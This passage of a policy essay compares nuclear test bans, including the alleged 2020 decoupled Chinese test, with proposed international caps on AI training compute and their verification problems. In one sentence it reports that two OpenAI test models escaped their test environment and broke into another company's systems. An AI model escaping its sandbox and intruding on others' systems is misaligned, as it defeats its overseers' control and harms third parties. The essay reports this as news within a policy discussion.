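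The National Academy of Sciences considered the problem in its 2012 study, which Liang summarises. The largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, but in rock like that at Lop Nur the committee expected a factor of 20 to 40. According to SWP, the State Department puts the 2020 event at 10 tons if nothing muffled it. With decoupling, the true yield would have been

10 tons × 20 to 40 = 200 to 400 tons

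The actual range is wider because the starting figure is uncertain. NORSAR estimates 3 to 15 tons, which gives 60 to 600 tons after the same multiplication. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology work, said a large enough chamber could have hidden hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

SWP then argues that 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, since the larger figure assumes that China muffled the explosion, and the seismic record contains no independent proof that it did. Without that assumption, the record shows an event equivalent to about ten tons of explosive, which a mine or a construction project could produce.

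Decoupling is also risky for the state that tries it. The Academy's committee thought "the uncertainty in the actual amount of decoupling" would be a difficult technical problem, since a government could not know beforehand how well the chamber would work. A test might yield more than its designers expected, and each further test would add to the risk of discovery.

### What small explosions could add

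This verification gap matters to the extent that a state could learn from explosions small enough to evade verification. The table compares the Academy's 2012 findings with the possible readings of the 2020 signal.

| Yield | What it could add to a weapons programme | Fit with the 2020 signal |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above the start of a chain reaction | Safety tests; answers to some questions about design codes; checks of some unboosted fission designs | Too weak to account for the signal |
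| Under 100 tons | Safety tests; development of low-yield, unboosted fission weapons | Fits if nothing muffled the explosion |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs; checks of some untested ones; proof tests of compact weapons | Fits if the American account of decoupling is right |
| Several kilotons, more than once | New strategic weapons well outside a state's test experience | Does not fit |

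The value of any of these tests also depends on what the state already knows. A state new to nuclear weapons could check a simple fission bomb below a kiloton, but the Academy concluded in 2002 that it would need repeated larger explosions to master boosted weapons. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and would learn little. China is in between. It has tested hydrogen bombs, but it has only 45 explosions to check its computer simulations against, and SWP notes that its instruments at the time were comparatively crude.

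A test of a few hundred tons would be valuable to a country in that position. According to the Academy's 2002 estimates, an experienced power can do some of the work on a hydrogen bomb's primary at that yield. A test that small would not be enough to prove a new hydrogen bomb.

Analysts have suggested several reasons why China might have tested, including to check the safety of a warhead. American engineers ran a series of very small tests in the 1950s to make sure that a warhead would not go off if an accident detonated its explosive at one point. SWP considers 200 to 400 tons too much for such a test, unless it went wrong. Rodgers and Bermudez cite an American safety test of December 1957 that unexpectedly released 500 tons and forced people to leave part of the Nevada test site. A safety test that went wrong would explain a single event, but not the continuing programme that the United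 States alleges.

Another possible reason for a test is to develop a weapon for limited use in a regional war. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads of less than 10 kilotons, and tests of a few hundred tons would suit that work. China may also want smaller warheads, either to put several on one missile or to fit new hypersonic weapons. Rodgers and Bermudez add that China could have been studying how to detect other countries' hidden tests.

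None of this explains the most visible change in China's arsenal, its growth from somewhat over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600. As PISM points out, that growth does not require new test explosions. Hidden tests at the alleged yields could help China develop new low-yield weapons and give it some confidence in modified designs, but they would make little difference to the number of hydrogen bombs aimed at the United States.

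### Trump's order

The accusation against China came after an American threat to test. On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, soon said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, nevertheless proposed preparing for Russian tests at Novaya Zemlya.

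DiNanno's speech gave the order a different meaning. He said that Trump's phrase "an equal basis" referred to secret tests by Russia and China, which both countries deny conducting. Yeaw explained that it meant responding to the standard those countries had set, not setting off explosions in the atmosphere on the scale of the first hydrogen bomb. If that standard is a muffled explosion of a few hundred tons, matching it would break the American testing moratorium of 1992.

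Nobody in the administration has publicly committed to that. On 24 March 2026 DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that officials had "made no decision" on what a testing programme would look like, but he did not rule out underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. He said the Chinese programme involved yields in the hundreds of tons and put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

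His complaint has some merit, because if China is testing, it learns more from each explosion than the United States would. But for the same reason, China would gain the most if American tests freed it to test openly. SWP sees no problem with American warheads that urgently requires a nuclear test.

The practical and legal barriers to a test are lower than the political ones. Under a Clinton-era directive, the weapons agency could carry out a simple explosion within six to ten months. A fully instrumented test would take two to three years, and tests for a new weapon up to five. SWP also describes a clause in the American moratorium that permits testing if another country tests, and suggests that the charges against China and Russia might serve as a justification. If that description is right, India, Pakistan and North Korea satisfied the clause long before those charges, so the law probably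 isn't what has held American presidents back.

### The missing ratifications

Russia had weakened the treaty two years before Trump's order. It ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, to put itself on the same footing as the United States. Russia remains a signatory, as do the United States and China. International law forbids signatories from defeating the treaty's purpose, but no court or inspector can enforce this duty.

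After Tonga's ratification in 2026 the treaty has 179 parties, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports. It still lacks nine of the 44 that it needs:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia has signed but withdrawn its ratification.

Supporters of the treaty long hoped that American ratification would lead the remaining countries to ratify one after another, but Osugi now fears that one country's test will set off a series of tests. The Trump administration opposes the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, so American ratification is a distant prospect. By August 2026 the United States had not paid that year's contribution to the monitoring organisation, whose station supplied the evidence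 against China.

New START, the last treaty that limited the number of American and Russian strategic warheads, expired on 5 February 2026, the day before DiNanno's speech. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* argues that the halt to testing is now the only meaningful constraint left. That makes the halt more valuable, but it is a poor substitute for limits on numbers, because the United States, Russia and China can all build more of the warheads they have already tested.

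Proposals for repairing the ban mostly concern transparency. SWP wants China to accept inspections, share more data from its stations and announce civilian underground explosions in advance. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest visits between the American, Russian and Chinese test sites and a common definition of a nuclear test. A panel advising the treaty's monitoring body had said that all signatories already understand the treaty to require zero yield (CTBTO, 2019), but the text does not spell this out.

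If the United States insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez would rather have an agreement that allows small, monitored explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, than secret tests with no limit. Such a rule would be easier to verify than a total ban. But it would permit larger explosions than France sought in the 1990s, including some of the work on compact weapons and hydrogen-bomb primaries that the ban was meant to prevent, and China would benefit most.

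The United States is also trying to improve detection. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site, along with tracers that imitate the gases from a nuclear test. Instruments recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and escaping gas. The agency said the experiment was aimed especially at decoupled explosions, "the type of test" it said China had conducted in 2020. Better models might help analysts reinterpret old recordings, but the 2020 event would still lack good recordings from a second and third station.

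On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen, China. Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation. The three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms-control talks. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, found no specific reductions in the declaration and no timetable for negotiating any. Neither account mentions a promise on nuclear testing.

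## Proposals to cap AI training when strong models are already public

Nuclear test bans limit explosions, which weapon designers need and other countries can often detect. The draft AI treaties most similar to test bans would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and requires thousands of specialised chips for the most advanced models.

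Negotiators would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Training compute serves as a substitute because inspectors can count chips and estimate operations.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their frontier models private and let customers use the models over the internet. Open-weight models have published parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. The best of them set a public floor, which is the level of capability that no agreement can take back.

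### The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development in time. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the institute published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that might last decades, aimed at preventing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

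The draft sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report their code, data and expected compute in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

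A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology. Either the American or the Chinese inspectors could refuse a training run in the middle range, so each government could veto medium-sized projects anywhere in the coalition.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they thought models trained below it with 2025 methods would not be dangerous, and because they wanted a margin for better methods. The limit is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier and used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

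To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility, and gives countries 120 days to find, register and move such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. On optimistic assumptions about the chips' speed, a hidden cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

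The limit on further training is easier to break. At the same speed, 16 chips would reach 10²³ operations in about ten weeks. Someone could exceed the limit by training an open-weight model small enough to run on that hardware, without owning a cluster that had to be declared.

Finding the existing chips would also get harder as clusters got smaller. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is very hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, where governments would have to rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

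The draft allows people to keep using existing AI models. Inspectors would check that declared chips were running old models and not training new ones. One way is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

### The limits on research

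A cap on compute alone would not stop models from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. The draft would therefore ban research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or require that research to be monitored. The same restrictions would apply to research on spreading training across many small sites and on improving the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

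Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they think enforcement is feasible because few people do the work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This might expose a large secret project, but according to the draft's commentary, a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

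The commentary cites the 150-kiloton test limit of 1974 as a precedent for the draft's use of a numerical limit. It compares the draft's gradual start, with the largest data centres declared first, to the 1963 test ban's omission of underground tests, which were hard to detect. For setting a cap below what countries already have, it cites instead naval and missile treaties that required countries to scrap ships and warheads.

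Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for the agreement yet, and suggest starting with transparency measures. They also warn that the agreement would have been technically sufficient when they wrote, but might not be later.

### An earlier draft that would ban possession

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already drafted a shorter treaty for a global compute cap. It starts from the same 10²⁴ FLOP limit and regulates models from 10²¹ FLOP upwards, but it would ban governments and civilians from possessing, transferring or using a model above the limit, as well as developing one.

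If strong models were already public, the Miotti–Wasil draft would require everyone with a copy of a large open-weight model to delete it, and governments would have to search private computers to enforce the rule. Scher and colleagues considered it infeasible to stop people from using published models, so they proposed only to prevent large modifications.

Miotti and Wasil also dealt differently with better training methods. Their draft expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time, and it has countries review the compute limit at least once a year instead of banning research. This would spare researchers much surveillance, but countries would have to keep agreeing to lower the limit. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it. This avoids the problem that has kept the 1996 test ban out of force, but a treaty between two minor AI powers would restrain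 very little.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Support for slowing AI development grew within the industry during 2026. In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories thought companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

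OpenAI had disclosed the previous week that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

The letter sets no threshold and does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saw this as one reason so many people could sign, since they had to agree only on preparing to act. More than 1,200 people eventually signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

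Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. He proposed three steps:

- independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries
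- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified

Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development.

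In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation instead. It included a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve future frontier models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the idea but considered it far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published the day after Amodei's second essay, Lifland (2026) called for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then reaching an international deal. He named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft as one option for the deal. He thinks making the risks very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

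Lifland's group also modelled how much time different measures would gain. The delays below are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the last one:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic has promised to try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

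| Measure | Delay to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Starting one large training run 6 weeks late, with research continuing | 2–3 days |

These forecasts come from a model and depend on the assumption that a company applies the waiting period to every improvement, however small. If they are roughly right, postponing a training run achieves little while research continues, which supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for limiting research as well as compute.

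### Why governments have refused

The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei's plan gives the Global Times some basis for its complaint, because it would combine a slowdown with continued restrictions on chips for China. It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a cap that protected the American lead. Washington would also be hard to persuade if a compute cap applied equally to everyone, because American companies have trained the largest known models and the United States would therefore give up the most. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

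### The models anyone can download

How much a cap could still prevent depends on how far the best private models are ahead of the public ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate had put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

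The lag is longer for some abilities that worry governments. According to an October update in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. But public models can already do valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and other tasks that had made Anthropic's models profitable.

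Several leading open-weight models used more compute than the proposed cap would allow. The figures in this table are Epoch AI's:

| Open-weight model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ cap | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 4.8×10²⁴ | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9×10²⁴ | 4.9 | 140.8 |
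| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4×10²⁴ | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but Epoch gives no compute estimate for it. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models, open and closed, above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

A developer who obeyed the cap would begin by training models worse than those anyone could download for free. The cap would mainly slow the improvement of publicly available models and keep companies from training models more capable than the best that already exist. The companies' best models would stay private only if nobody stole or published their parameters.

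Delay would also allow stronger models to become public. If public models stayed four months behind the best private ones during a year of negotiations, the public models at the end of that year would be better than the best private models at its start. A treaty could not undo that, even if it kept the same compute limit.

### How long a cap would hold

Better training methods would gradually let developers do more within the same limit. Let *F* be the compute of the frontier model they want to match, *C* the cap, and *g* the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap is worth *C* × *g*ᵗ operations at the original efficiency. It matches the frontier model when that equals *F*, so

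t = ln(F/C) / ln(g)

The largest training compute estimate among the models mentioned here is 5×10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch, which made the estimate, labels it speculative. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, training efficiency would have to improve 500-fold before a permitted run could match Grok 4.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, which they take from a 2024 study by Ho and others of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. At that rate, models trained under the cap would take about 5.7 years to reach Grok 4's level. The other rates in the next table are assumptions chosen to show how much this delay depends on the pace of research.

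Raw compute may exaggerate how much developers still have to improve. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 on Epoch's index (148.2 against 147.4) with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. In a comparison with firmer numbers, DeepSeek's updated R1 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, three months after Sonnet's release. The last column of the table therefore starts from Kimi K2.5, which leaves only a 5.8-fold improvement to make.

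| Yearly efficiency gain | Time to match Grok 4, from its own compute (500-fold) | Time to match it, from Kimi K2.5's compute (5.8-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 15.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 3× | 5.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 0.4 years |

The shorter times are also questionable, because developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, so equal scores may hide a real difference in ability. Some developers may also save compute by training on a stronger model's outputs. They could still do this under a cap, since the stronger models would remain in use, but it could not take them far beyond those models.

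Restrictions on research could lengthen all these times. If they cut the yearly gain from 3 to 1.5, the cap would hold for 15 years by the first calculation and more than four by the second. Progress also comes in jumps that a yearly average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery made in secret could use up much of the time a cap was meant to provide.

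The times would also be longer if new methods save more compute in larger runs. Suppose a method saves a factor of ten in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only a factor of two in a run of 10²⁴. A developer under the cap would get only the smaller saving, so a rate measured at the frontier would overstate how quickly the cap erodes. Researchers also couldn't test new methods in large runs, so they might miss some that work only at that scale.

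Governments could respond by lowering the cap. To hold capability constant against a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. The largest cluster exempt from inspection would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

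Developers can also get more from a model without further training, by giving it more computing time for each problem or better instructions. The draft's compute limits do not cover this. Scher and colleagues thought the risk acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once models could automate a substantial part of that research, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. A year later, Amodei described AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main reason for faster progress. If he is right, an agreement that left existing frontier models in unrestricted use would give developers a powerful way to weaken the cap.

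## Where the comparison between warheads and AI models holds and fails

People who propose AI treaties often cite nuclear agreements as precedents, though sometimes cautiously. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about one such treaty, said the precedents showed that governments had done similar things "to some extent", but not that the proposal was normal. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue more broadly against the comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*. They accept that bombs and advanced AI models both depend on scarce physical inputs, but think the differences matter more. McNamara (2024) finds some of the parallels useful and others irrelevant in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*.

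Most people in this debate compare AI with nuclear weapons in general, or with the control of uranium and plutonium. A test ban, by contrast, leaves materials and laboratories alone and forbids only test explosions, on the theory that weapon designers can't get much further without them. A cap on training resembles a test ban only if AI developers depend on large training runs in a similar way.

### How much the next advance depends on the forbidden act

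Weapon designers' need for test explosions has changed slowly. Fifty years of better computers may have made some early fission designs possible without testing, but probably not boosted or thermonuclear weapons. A test ban could therefore rely for decades on designers needing explosions to develop those more advanced weapons.

With today's methods, developers also need large training runs to build the most capable models, but the computing needed for any given ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If nuclear designers had progressed at the slowest of those rates, a test that needed 20 kilotons would have needed only about 250 tons four years later (20,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 247), below the roughly 500 tons that the test ban's monitoring network can recognise.

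A new approach to AI might need far less computing from the start. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty would fail if such an approach succeeded. This is one reason they want to restrict research, which no test ban has done.

Negotiators also know much less about what a given compute limit would prevent. The National Academy of Sciences could list what an experienced nuclear power would gain from a test of 10 tons, 1 kiloton or 20 kilotons, but nobody can draw up a similarly reliable list for training compute. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He and his colleagues therefore favour conservative limits, but these would probably forbid many harmless models along with any dangerous ones.

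### What other countries can observe

Other countries can often detect a nuclear explosion from its seismic waves without the tester's cooperation, but a training run produces no such signal. Baker (2023) adds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that uranium centrifuges scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can find some distance away, and that AI has no obvious equivalent.

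Large data centres are visible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reproduces a photograph of a 960-megawatt data centre campus beside a nuclear power plant and describes both as detectable and monitorable. But a satellite photograph of the building doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the chips or trustworthy records of what the chips had done.

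A compute cap would depend on inspection much more than a test ban does, because AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the seismic signals that point to a possible nuclear test. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI arms control with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to investigate such signals and Washington wanted seven.

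The main reply is that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which governments can track. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium. He suggests building verification mechanisms into the chips, such as a log of their activity that would show signs of tampering. Inspectors would check that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had altered them. He roughly estimates that, if the rules covered only very large data-centre projects, the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

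States have also allowed inspections near valuable secrets. AMC Insights (2026) describes how Soviet inspectors monitored a missile plant in Utah under a 1987 treaty, while Americans checked every truck leaving a Soviet plant. Under a later treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid their shape. Baker concludes that nuclear experience justifies "qualified optimism" about verifying AI agreements. His main conditions are that engineers develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, and that governments start with a limited system they can expand.

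Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and their record supports both sides. As far as Baker could establish, no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. But under the original rules, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to those that inspectors visited, and the agency learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many countries then accepted stronger rules, but in 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries under those rules for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

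If AI inspections went the same way, declared data centres would be manageable and hidden ones would be the main problem. Barnett says this problem could grow because smugglers move chips without records, governments may refuse to open military data centres, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many small sites. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but a hidden project needs only enough chips for one run, which could be a small share of the total. If governments stopped trusting the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it. A shutdown would be much easier to check, but governments would also lose the use of existing models.

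As critics argue, outsiders can't verify a training cap the way they verify a test ban. Chip tracking works well for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but it becomes less effective as developers learn to train capable models with fewer.

### Confidence in a design and a finished system

A nuclear test destroys the device and leaves its designers with evidence that the design works. They still have to manufacture warheads, fit them to missiles or aircraft, and persuade the armed forces to rely on them. Before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, American officials expected such bombs to enter the stockpile eighteen months after the test. A government that detected a rival's test would usually have some time to respond.

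When a training run ends, the developer has a working model. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. If inspectors discovered a forbidden run a week after it finished, copies of the model could already be anywhere in the world.

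A developer could offer to delete a model, but nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. In ordinary training, engineers keep copies on many chips and save intermediate versions. By contrast, when South Africa gave up its six bombs, inspectors had a physical stock of uranium to account for.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as further training. Test bans depended less on timing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing long after they had built hydrogen bombs, and the ban still restrained new designs.

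An AI developer might also need to break the rule only once. The United States typically used about six explosions to develop a new warhead. If other countries had a 30 percent chance of detecting each secret test, and the chances were independent, the probability of detecting at least one of six would be

1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88

A single secret training run with the same 30 percent chance of detection would succeed 70 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and the chance of catching a training run may be higher, because a very large one occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, while an explosion is over in an instant. Even if inspectors stopped the run partway through, the developer might keep a usable intermediate version.

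A failed AI training run is also easier to hide than a failed nuclear test. Seismologists abroad could tell that North Korea's first test was weak, but a company whose training run goes badly can try again without outsiders learning of it. The company does not need much confidence in the model beforehand either, because it can test the finished model as often as it likes.

Late detection would matter less if a model needed a lot of computing power to do serious harm. Barnett points out that some dangerous uses might be possible only in large data centres that governments already monitored. Inspectors there could look for forbidden work or allow only approved models to run. This would do more to stop a developer who wanted thousands of copies of a model to carry out research than someone who needed only one copy to plan an attack.

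### Public knowledge and public models

Publicly available AI gives people more than published nuclear knowledge did. In the 1960s, three physicists designed a fission bomb from published sources, but they had only a design. A person who downloads an open-weight model has the finished system and needs only suitable chips to run it.

The sophistication of weapons that a state could build without testing also rose slowly. In the 1960s, experts thought such a state could build a bulky fission bomb, and by 2002 they thought it could build a considerably lighter one. Negotiators could therefore spend years on a test ban that would still protect much the same boundary between simple and advanced weapons. Public AI models have recently trailed the best private ones by a few months, so an AI cap has to begin sooner. It must also slow the improvement of public models by limiting the new models that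 anyone could publish.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares AI training to uranium enrichment because both depend on a hard-to-produce input that governments might regulate. The comparison works fairly well for chips but fails for model weights (the trained parameters). A thief who stole a warhead design would still need plutonium, but a thief who stole a model's weights would already have what the expensive chips were used to produce.

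The draft treaty would let a person own 16 H100 chips without declaring them, and a thief might need no more than that to run a stolen model. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 have 1.28 terabytes, just enough to hold the largest open models. The best private models may be bigger, but engineers can often compress a model with some loss of quality.

Chips are also reusable. A cluster can train one model after another, and each model can run in any number of places, whereas the four kilograms of plutonium in a warhead can be used in only one warhead at a time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a country openly broke the agreement they propose, its existing chips might let it advance before others could intervene. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they decided against this so that people could keep the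 benefits of existing models.

### Civilian uses and private companies

Civilians lost very little when nuclear testing stopped, because few countries had much use for peaceful explosions. A cap on AI training, however, would forbid models that might be valuable in medicine, science and business. McNamara mentions better treatments for disease and lower carbon emissions among the hoped-for benefits of advanced AI.

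Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clearer line between peaceful and military use than AI does. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has cooperation agreements with nearly 50 countries that aim to preserve this separation. An AI model has no such line, because the same system that helps a chemist find a drug might help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

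This is a strong objection to licensing AI by purpose but a weaker one to a compute cap, which would stop all large training runs, whatever the models were for. That makes the cap easier to apply, but it would also block more useful models. Scher and colleagues would reduce this loss by exempting narrow systems, but they accept that their treaty would still sacrifice useful capabilities.

To cap AI capability, a government would also have to restrain different people. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and paid the laboratories that tested them. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. McNamara adds that AI experts' interests are more closely tied to commerce than those of nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

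International inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear power plants, so private ownership does not make control impossible, but it does make compensating those who would lose from a cap harder. The American government won over its weapons laboratories by funding underground tests after 1963 and stockpile stewardship after 1995. AI companies and their investors have committed far larger sums, expecting to sell better models, and no government has offered to replace that income. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint and the public to resist it more as people come to depend on AI.

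### The advantage of whoever leads

A halt to nuclear testing favoured the countries that had tested most, because they kept their data. This was partly why India refused to sign the 1996 treaty. Under the draft AI treaty, companies that had already trained strong private models could keep using them, while their competitors could not legally train equivalents. China could object to this much as India did to the test ban.

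But the leader would also give up more than the nuclear powers did. Hydrogen bombs had long been powerful enough to destroy any city, so by 1996 the established powers gained little from making them stronger. One of the features that Klyman and Piliero say set AI apart is that its advantages "don't plateau." If they are right, a leading country would value each further year of progress, and a cap would cancel much of the benefit of having more chips than its rivals.

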